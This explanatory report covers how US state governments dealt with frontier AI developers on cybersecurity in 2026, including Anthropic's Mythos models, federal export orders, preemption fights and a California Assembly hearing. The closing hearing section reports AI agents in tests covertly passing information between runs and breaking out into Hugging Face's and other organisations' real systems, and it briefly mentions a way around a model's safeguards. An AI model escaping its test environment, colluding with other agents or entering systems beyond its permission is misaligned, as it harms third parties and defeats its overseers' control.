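# How State Governments Engage Frontier AI Developers on Security Risks

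## Why states deal directly with AI developers

A frontier AI developer, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. State laws that regulate these companies add their own thresholds for computing power and revenue. A subnational government is any government below the national level, such as a state, province, territory, county or city. State engagement means direct dealings between a state government and a developer about security, whether voluntary or required by law.

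Most direct contact between state governments and AI developers dates from 2025 and 2026 and took place in the United States, where no federal statute governs the safety of frontier AI. American states run courts, benefit payments and driving licences on computers that they are responsible for defending. Over the same two years, AI models became very good at finding the security flaws that intruders use. State officials contact the developers because their staff know most about what the next model can do and decide when outsiders will get it.

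### Four positions

A state can approach a developer as a defender of its own systems, a customer, a lawmaker or an enforcer of the law. Different offices usually hold these roles, and what a state can find out depends a good deal on which office asks.

A state's chief information security officer (CISO) is typically responsible for defending the government's computers. The CISO wants AI developers to forecast what an upcoming model could do to the kinds of software the state runs, when people outside the company will have access to the model, and which fixes to expect before then. Unless a contract or statute requires it, a developer doesn't have to answer, so what the CISO learns depends on the company's goodwill and on how well the CISO asks.

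States buy AI models, or services that run on them, and their staff want to know where the state's data goes and who can read it. A state has some leverage because it can write terms into a contract and refuse to sign. That leverage is limited, partly because developers have standard terms. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest model for security work, states that the company retains data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. States also get a lot of AI inside products bought from other companies. In the *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* (2026), a survey run every two years by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers and the consulting firm Deloitte, one state CISO complained of vendors who switch on AI features in software that agencies already use. The state's contract is then with the vendor, and it may have no agreement with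 the developer.

Legislators want to know which dangers AI developers foresee and how they guard against them. They can require developers by law to publish or report this information, while a CISO can only request it. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm, including large cyberattacks, according to Pluribus News (Jenkins, 2026). However, legislation is slow, and a federal law could override it (preemption).

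An attorney general usually gets involved after something has gone wrong. The office wants evidence of what the company knew and did, and it can demand documents, sue and seek penalties. But it can act only if the company may have broken a law, and building a model with alarming abilities does not by itself break one.

These roles conflict. A developer that tells a state's CISO about a weakness is also telling a government whose attorney general can sue it and whose legislature can regulate it, a risk the company's lawyers will recognize. Cities and counties mostly act only as defenders and customers, so developers have less to fear from them but also less reason to respond to them.

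### Software flaws and Claude Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner never allowed, such as release files or run a stranger's commands. An exploit is a method of using that mistake. A flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to fix it. Makers fix a flaw with a patch, a corrected piece of the program that every user then has to install.

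A newly found software flaw remains a danger until someone reports it to the maker, the maker writes a patch, and each user installs it. For software it buys, a state controls only the installation. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw. A county that installs patches once a month may be exposed to a publicly known flaw for several weeks.

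Defenders can use a model that finds security flaws in code to fix them, and attackers can use the same model to break in. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender wants to find them all and must then wait for patches. Defenders do have an advantage in that software makers hold their own source code and can search it before release. Which side benefits more depends heavily on who gets the model first and how long it takes the other side to get it.

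Anthropic acted on this reasoning on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general release. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Anthropic was describing its own product and chose the examples, but it had reported all three cases to the software's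 maintainers and they had issued patches, which is better evidence than a benchmark score.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that these included operators of power, water, healthcare and telecommunications systems.

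Later models have surpassed Mythos Preview. Anthropic upgraded it to Mythos 5 in June and to Mythos 5.2 by November. In a company test that month, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

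No state government was among Glasswing's launch partners, and Anthropic's reasoning did not make one an obvious choice. In a statement to Cybersecurity Dive about the June expansion, the company said that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. California, the most populous state, has about 39 million. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was admitted. States were to benefit indirectly, through patches to the commercial software they share with everyone else. Those patches may be the larger part of what Glasswing could do for states, but they do little for a benefits system that a contractor wrote for one state twenty years ago, because no software company in the programme has a reason to search that code.

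The announcement raised questions for state officials to put to Anthropic about their own systems and how long the head start would last. Anthropic had also offered in it to work with local and state representatives as well as federal ones, which gave those officials an opening to approach the company. Fourteen states, led by New York, wrote to AI companies on 4 May and asked them to take more account of state and local interests when developing and releasing models. That same month, Anthropic held a series of cybersecurity briefings that drew more than 100 senior public-sector technology officials, a spokesperson told Jenkins. Experts had suggested that states had six to nine months before hackers gained access to frontier models. Utah's chief information officer, Alan Fuller, worried that the state might not be able to build up its defences in that time.

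### What the states have to defend with

Fuller also told Jenkins that states were "under-resourced". People who make this complaint usually cite the NASCIO and Deloitte survey, in which 22% of state CISOs were confident they could protect public data, down from 48% in 2022.

The question was "How confident are you that your state's information assets are protected from cyberthreats?", and the 22% are those who answered "extremely" or "very" confident. The share who were "not very confident" rose from 13% to 20%, so much of the movement was into the middle of the scale. The respondents were the CISOs of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands, so the survey is close to a full count of such officials, but 22% is only about eleven people. Deloitte's *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026), the press release for the survey,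 gives 26% instead. That may be a mistake, because the study gives 22% in both its text and its chart, and 26% is its figure for a different question, about local government and public universities.

The drop was not a reaction to Mythos, because NASCIO and Deloitte sent out their questions in late October 2025, more than five months before Anthropic's announcement. Worry about AI-enabled attacks had eased by then, from 71% of CISOs in 2024 to 55%. CISOs reported more ordinary obstacles, with 65% listing old infrastructure in their top five and 59% listing lack of money.

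Figures from New York suggest that officials can also become less confident while their defences improve. The state began paying for shared defences for its counties and towns in 2023, when it received reports of 14 ransomware incidents (attacks that lock a victim's files until somebody pays). It received no reports in the first four months of 2026, Colin Ahern, the state's director of security and intelligence, told a congressional subcommittee that May. Four months in one state do not prove much, and Ahern was arguing for more funding.

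The budget figures are harder to explain away. In the 2024 survey no CISO reported a cut. In 2026, 16% did, and a further 55% had either a flat budget or a rise of no more than 5%, which higher wages and software prices can easily swallow. The share with a rise of 6% or more fell from 40% to 22%. (The question printed under the chart refers to 2023 and 2024. That looks like a leftover from the previous edition, but it leaves some doubt about which years the officials had in mind.)

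Federal help shrank at the same time. Three cuts matter here.

- The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or MS-ISAC, is the body through which state and local governments exchange warnings of cyber threats. It had provided free monitoring and other services to 18,000 organisations, according to Quinlan (2026), in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*. After the federal government withdrew its funding in 2025, the centre began to charge for membership. In 2024, 57% of states turned to it when they had an incident. In the 2026 survey 24% did. GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) reported in June on an attempt by Senator Mark Warner to bring the money back.
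- The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program dates from 2021 and obliged states to pass at least 80% of the money on to local services. It expired in September 2025. A bill to renew it through 2033 moved forward in the House and then stalled in the Senate. State and local associations asked senators for $300 million a year in June 2026, as SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) reported, and technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal in November, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).
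- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps states with computer defence, lost about a third of its staff in a year. Ahern said that New York now got less help from it, and less and poorer intelligence.

The cuts compound one another. Ahern pointed out that the grant rules forbid states to spend the money on MS-ISAC membership, so a town could not use one federal programme to make up for the loss of the other. Election offices had their own information-sharing centre, which since March 2025 has offered only limited services to paying members. NPR's *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that two Democrats in Congress sent a letter two months before the midterms asking why the administration had still not paid out more than $39.6 million for election security.

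Tennessee has managed fairly well, but its 95 counties and their towns and schools remain vulnerable. Kristin Darby, the state's chief information officer, who oversees computing for 21 agencies and about 45,000 state employees, told the same subcommittee on 21 May that the state's own cybersecurity does not rely on federal money. Many local governments, however, have no IT staff, and several joined the state's programme without basic monitoring or a plan for responding to an attack (Darby, 2026). Tennessee received about $21 million over four rounds of grants and gave nearly all of it to such places. The money protected 89,684 computers and other devices, mostly through subscription monitoring services that end if payments stop. A break-in at a county office also puts the state at risk, because state and local systems are often connected.

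Darby also spoke about Mythos. She granted that governments might get an early look at such models, but worried that the gap between controlled release and general availability kept getting shorter, leaving software makers too little time to write and distribute patches. Until a patch arrives, the government's own security staff must limit the damage, and may have to disconnect a system or shut off part of it. A county with a part-time technician cannot do that at short notice. She asked Congress for emergency money that could arrive within days rather than months, and for immediate warning of new zero-days.

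Darby was asking for money, which gave her a strong reason to make the danger sound close, but she was right about the timing. Less than three weeks after she testified, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) described it as a Mythos-class model with filters that pass risky security requests to a different model. The filters are meant to keep the most dangerous abilities away from ordinary users. Even so, the public version came nine weeks after the first announcement, which is time for about two rounds of patches at an office that installs them monthly. Anthropic set the release date, not Congress or Tennessee, so a state that wanted to plan around it had good reason to ask the company.

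## How federal oversight differs from state engagement

The federal government usually learns about a new model before any state does. It has intelligence agencies, a body that tests frontier models, and the power to control exports. But nearly all its dealings with frontier AI developers in 2026 were voluntary. The main exception was an emergency order that made Anthropic switch off two models within hours. California had a binding statute in force all year, so the contrast officials often draw between formal federal oversight and informal state contact is mostly wrong for 2026. The federal advantage was access to secret information and unreleased models, and a state can sensibly leave most work that depends on either to the federal government.

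### Testing agreements and briefings

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. It signed the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Developers give federal staff access to their models so the staff can look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. States are not parties to the agreements, which are voluntary and give CAISI no power to stop a release.

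Federal testing before release also does not amount to federal approval. Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours in total to find weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The US government made the company withdraw the model three days after launch.

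Congress got its information through briefings. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff in separate classified sessions on the same Thursday. A committee aide told Axios (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*) that the companies discussed their newest models, what those models meant for the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI also briefed several other committees and the White House that week. The aide described an exchange of information, with no model access for the committee and no commitment from either company.

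A state legislature could arrange a similar meeting, but without the classified part. People need a federal security clearance to attend a classified briefing, and although some state officials have one, a federal agency still decides what they may see. Attendees also can't repeat what they hear to the county technicians who have to act on it, so a warning that a certain kind of software will need emergency patches next month would be of little use. These limits matter most for intelligence about foreign attackers.

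Anthropic also held sessions for the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* reported that they focused on defence against attacks that use models such as Mythos Preview. Again the company gave information and the agencies took on no duties. Anthropic was advising the agencies about a model they were not supposed to use. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it objected to uses of its technology in autonomous weapons and surveillance. President Trump had then ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company had sued.

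*Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal agency technology leaders still lacked clear White House direction in June on how to get Mythos. A state official who attended one of Anthropic's public-sector briefings that May may not have been far behind a federal counterpart.

### The June order and the August framework

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026, after postponing an earlier and stronger version. One clause gave the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue directives and guidance to "facilitate access to cybersecurity tools and services" for several groups, including state and local authorities. Where appropriate, those tools could include "covered frontier models", models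 whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the government sets in secret.

For states, this clause is a weak promise. CISA's binding directives apply to federal civilian agencies, so states and counties get guidance. The order depends on money Congress has already appropriated, and it creates no right anyone can enforce in court. CISA must also carry it out with a reduced staff. A state CISO could still write to the agency, cite the clause, and ask which tools are available, to whom and from what date. If the answer is vague, the state would know not to include those tools in its plans.

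The same order created a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury leads it with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, confirms them and decides which patches should go out first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The order doesn't list state governments as participants, though they would benefit from faster patches.

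Under the order, the NSA's director decides which unreleased models count as covered, based on classified tests. The order does not mention CAISI and gives CAISI's parent institute only a consulting role, through the Secretary of Commerce. A developer may give the federal government a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the government and the developer then choose together. The order states that none of this authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

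The White House had finished the voluntary framework by early August and invited OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic to discuss it on 4 August, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). It did not publish the text, explain how testers would report their findings, or say whether a developer's customers would see any results. States are among those customers. They can ask a vendor whether it submitted a model for federal testing and what it changed as a result, roughly as Channel Insider advised businesses to do. A developer's decision to take part or stay out would not prove whether its model is secure.

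### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the new term in official communications. Searches for later federal documents may therefore need both terms.

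*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the two-page accord. Companies should control what their models can do, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint the auditor or set a testing method. The accord gives state governments no role.

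Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

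The federal role may change soon. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, which has until around the end of January 2027 (120 days) to recommend what the federal government should do about AI. Its work includes a review of how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) lists religious organisations, technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure among the groups the force will consult, but not state governments. A state that wants to influence the recommendations on incident reporting would need to send its views before the January deadline.

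### The order that shut down Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a government licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

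The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. These rules cover technology as well as physical goods, and they treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A new regulation normally requires public notice and comment, but the Commerce Department can skip both by sending one company an "is informed" letter that takes effect immediately, Lawfare explained. The department had used such letters fairly often to restrict semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security.

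The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic turned off both models for everyone because it could not tell foreign customers from Americans. Customers of a cloud service sign up with an email address and don't have to show a passport. They can also disguise their location with a commercial privacy service, as the R Street Institute, a think tank, pointed out.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read certain code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it showed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account, and the government did not publish its evidence.

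An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also raised legal doubts about whether letting someone use a model amounts to "releasing" the technology behind it. The letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any controlled information in their answers.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, and about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, confirmed that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports. Fable 5 began to return worldwide on 1 July.

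Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to look for security risks and address them, DW reported. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter of 26 June also recorded a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models, but gave no details. The summer's only binding federal order thus ended after 18 days with another loosely worded understanding between the company and the government.

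No state could have issued this order. The Constitution gives Congress authority over foreign trade, and Congress gave the Commerce Department the power to control exports. A state would need its own law allowing an official to block a release. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report incidents, but it doesn't let the state hold back a model. An attorney general can ask a judge to stop a company from breaking state law, but that requires evidence and usually takes much longer than ninety minutes. In that time, a state could only turn off a model on its own computers.

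A federal order can still harm states as customers. A state agency that adopted Fable 5 for security work on 9 June would have lost access to it on 12 June, with no warning and no right to object. Any state that depends on a frontier model for defence should have another model ready.

The episode is also the best test of the idea that federal oversight is formal. The order was binding, but the government sent it to Anthropic in an unpublished letter, with no prior hearing and very little explanation. Apart from issuing such orders, the government could mostly only make requests. It had no public procedure for deciding whether a model was safe enough to release. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

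### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute, or a court can find a state law preempted because it is incompatible with federal law. A federal agency can also preempt state law through regulation, but only within the authority Congress gave it. A president can't preempt state law by executive order alone.

Congress first considered a broad ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

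Trump then turned to the executive branch, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws the money in BEAD, a federal broadband programme, that was not meant for building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed. The order did not cancel any state law, but a state that kept one might lose grants and have to pay lawyers.

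Pam Bondi, then attorney general, announced the task force on 9 January 2026. On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The first serious court fight was over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a law against discrimination by automated systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted. On 27 April, a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court decided xAI's request for a longer block. On 14 May, before any court had ruled on the merits, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a much narrower replacement that takes effect in January 2027. Enforcement of the original law remained on hold in June, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

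Colorado's own working group had proposed the new wording in March, so the change was not clearly a win for the task force. The dispute also provides little evidence about security laws, because Colorado was regulating decisions on matters such as hiring, lending and housing, while California and New York regulate the development of frontier models.

In July, the two commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which laws like Colorado's would be preempted wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. By then Colorado had repealed the law that the FTC used as its example, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt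 state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November, and even a final policy statement would not bind a court.

Bills in Congress were a more serious threat. A bipartisan House draft in early June would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have had to address catastrophic risks and disclose them. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the draft would also have extended a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information.

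Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state frontier laws. Whether California's existing law would survive could depend on how a court read the word "new".

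On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that replaced this section with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protected people more than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

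The Justice Department has folded the litigation task force into a larger one. The new Super Intelligence Task Force began with a memorandum of 13 October and focuses mainly on the criminal misuse of AI by foreign states, gangs and fraudsters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. It took over the old group's staff and open matters. It also coordinates the department's own lawsuits, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. States may therefore still face federal suits.

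As of early December 2026, Congress has not preempted state laws regulating frontier AI, and neither the executive order nor the FTC's proposal has led a court to overturn one. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes a broad ban on state laws less likely but doesn't guarantee a federal floor, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto any that pass.

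### Which state activities preemption could affect

Federal preemption mainly threatens duties that states impose by statute. A broad federal law could end state requirements to publish safety plans, report incidents or submit to audits. It would also weaken informal contact, since a developer has more reason to respond to a state that could regulate it.

Federal preemption would hardly affect meetings between states and developers. A developer that agrees to brief a governor's staff does so voluntarily, so there is no state law to preempt. Preemption also would not affect how a state protects its own computers, chooses software or trains its employees.

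State purchasing is also fairly safe legally. Courts generally treat a state differently when it buys something than when it regulates, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act expressly protected state procurement. A state can therefore require vendors to report security flaws in the products it buys. Its legal position would be weaker if it used contracts to punish a developer for conduct unrelated to the purchase, because a court might see that as regulation.

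The July bill also preserved laws that apply to businesses in general, including state consumer protection laws. Eight attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI under those laws in October, as Zweifel-Keegan described in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*.

A state that wants its arrangements to last should therefore put what it can into contracts, which are less exposed than statutes to action by Congress. But a contract covers only the state's own purchases, so it can't replace a statute that protects everyone.

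### The case for one national standard

A dangerous frontier model could harm people far from the state where its developer is based. Developers can't easily train separate versions for California and Texas, so the strictest state may set the rules for the whole country, though its legislators answer only to their own voters. A company dealing with an emergency could also have to send several states different reports about the same event.

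The technology industry puts more weight on cost. At a Washington panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued that states might define AI products differently and impose conflicting requirements (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some online safety laws, for instance, require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do so. Schruers said small firms might leave states where compliance is too difficult.

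CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends heavily on the association's own assumptions, and it covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is of little use in judging a law that covers only the largest developers. The point about small firms also has little bearing on such a law, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to file reports in several states.

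State officials mostly accept that the federal government should regulate the largest risks. In November, governors of both parties proposed through the National Governors Association that the federal government oversee national and international dangers while states govern the use of AI in areas they already supervise, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made a similar distinction at the December panel. He also defended his bill, which would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He said states had acted because Congress had not, and he objected to a proposed three-year preemption period because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

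In September, attorneys general from 26 states went further and urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). They wanted mandatory safety tests and incident reports, with public findings. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that their letter also asked Congress to forbid preemption and let state officials enforce the federal rules.

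Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, suggested at the panel that Congress match the strongest state protections. Companies would then have a common standard, and courts could deal with the few direct conflicts that remained. A federal floor would come close to this, though someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. A state might require faster but less detailed incident reports than the federal law does, and it isn't obvious which law would apply.

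The argument for a single standard is strongest for the security of frontier models, where the risks cross borders and the best evidence may be secret. This argument supports passing a federal standard, but none exists as of December 2026. If Congress blocked state laws before writing its own rules, oversight of developers in the meantime would consist of the voluntary arrangements of 2026 and occasional emergency letters.

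### What to leave to the national government

States should leave classified tests of models' hacking ability, intelligence about foreign attackers, and export restrictions to federal agencies. States lack the clearances and legal authority for this work, and few could afford the staff. They should still defend their own systems themselves, and should not assume that a federal agency will share what it learns. A state CISO can contact the developer directly without waiting for the federal government.

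The table compares the main ways of dealing with a developer. The last column covers federal statutes, regulations, and orders such as the June letter.

| | Informal state meeting | State statute | Voluntary federal arrangement | Formal federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | None, unless the parties sign a contract or confidentiality agreement | Binds the developers it covers, unless a court blocks it or federal law preempts it | None; a developer can decline or leave | Binds developers nationwide and can override state law |
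| **Access to classified material** | Normally none; a federal agency must clear the officials and agree to share | None; a state cannot compel the release of federal secrets | Yes, for cleared federal officials and staff | Yes; the government may act on evidence it does not publish |
| **Access to models** | Only if the developer offers it | Usually documents and reports, not the model | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners, under the August framework | Depends on the rule; the June letter restricted access for others |
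| **Publicity** | Private, though public records laws may apply | The law is public; some reports may stay confidential | Mixed: Trump published the accord, but the White House kept the August framework private | Statutes and regulations are public; the government did not publish the June letter |
| **Remedy if the developer does not cooperate** | Stop buying, complain publicly or propose a law | Usually a civil penalty or a suit by the attorney general | Public criticism or an end to the arrangement | Penalties, refusal of a licence or a court case |

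## Holding a private briefing

A private briefing is a closed meeting in which a developer tells officials about a model's capabilities, risks or release plans. A state can ask for one without a new law or federal permission. A briefing is worth holding when officials face a decision that depends on information the company won't share publicly, such as a release date. For most other purposes, a public hearing is better because outsiders can check the answers later.

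### The dinner in Annapolis

Governor Wes Moore of Maryland planned to host AI executives for dinner at his official mansion in Annapolis on 20 April 2026, thirteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He wanted to discuss how to protect the state from cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Scoop*, published before the event. Microsoft is the only company the article names as sending executives. It also lists AI safety experts and Gina Raimondo, who ran the Commerce Department when its AI Safety Institute signed the first federal testing agreements. Moore also planned to discuss jobs lost to AI and how Maryland's economy could gain from it.

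Much of this account comes from one unnamed person close to the governor, who told Axios that Moore had talked privately with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic over the previous year. The talks were mainly about how Maryland could benefit from AI while protecting its residents, according to this person, who also said that Mythos had prompted Moore to bring AI leaders together. The talks with Amodei are better supported because Anthropic announced in 2025 that he had met Moore that summer. However, Anthropic described a conversation about getting public benefits to people who need them and did not mention security. OpenAI did not respond to Axios, so the unnamed person is the only source for the talks with Altman.

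As of early December 2026, it is not public who came to the dinner, what the companies told Moore, or whether Maryland changed anything as a result. His office does report on some of his meetings. For example, it published *Readout of Governor Moore's Historic Roundtable Discussion* after a visit by the king of Jordan.

Moore has taken several public steps on AI since then. He appointed a senior adviser in June. In September he published proposals that include holding companies responsible for releasing dangerous models (Curi, 2026, *Wes Moore links Washington's AI inaction to corruption and dark money*). In October he began forming a bipartisan group of governors to work on AI policy. The dinner may have influenced some of these steps, or he might have taken them all anyway.

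After President Trump met privately with AI executives at the White House in the week they signed the voluntary accord, Moore called the gathering a "billionaire boys club". CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* quotes him asking who in the room had argued for more transparency or regulation. People could fairly ask the same about the Annapolis briefing. The expected guests include safety experts, who may be the ones to make that case, but Axios did not name them.

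### What California learned in public

The California Assembly's cybersecurity and privacy committees questioned two developers at a joint hearing on 10 August 2026. OpenAI sent John Lindsay, who works on strategic security, and Anthropic sent Kyla Guru, its cyber threats policy manager. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) has the transcript.

Jacqui Irwin, who chairs the cybersecurity committee, began with the summer's accidents. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Lindsay blamed a combination of three unusual conditions: agents in separate test runs had improvised a way to pass information to each other, one of the models was a highly persistent internal prototype, and the tests ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. Irwin asked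 whether testing had stopped. Lindsay said OpenAI had halted the evaluations involved, redesigned the test environment and was restarting runs only when it was comfortable with the security.

Guru said the news had led Anthropic to search about 140,000 of its own test logs, and it found three cases in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. An outside evaluator had left an internet connection open, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had none.

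These answers were specific, and anyone can compare them with later reports. Follow-up questions drew out more detail. Lindsay had said that independent advisers were helping OpenAI, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked what he meant. He named the security company CrowdStrike and the research group Redwood Research, among others, and said the outside organisations would publish their own findings.

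Irwin asked whether the companies shared newly found flaws immediately with MS-ISAC, the states' warning centre, and with whom else. Neither witness said what MS-ISAC receives, although that mattered most to the state's own defenders. Lindsay talked about OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders and a letter offering several states up to $1 million in credits. When Irwin followed up, she asked only about the speed of patching. Guru explained that AI now writes patches well, but that installing them on old systems takes a long time and normally means shutting something down.

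They also put off the legal questions. Bauer-Kahan asked who should be liable when a model attacks somebody without human direction, and whether California's reporting thresholds were too high. Guru suggested reconsidering which models the law covers, but said she worked on the technical side and that a colleague would follow up. Lindsay said he was not a policy expert and could not classify the Hugging Face incident until the investigation ended.

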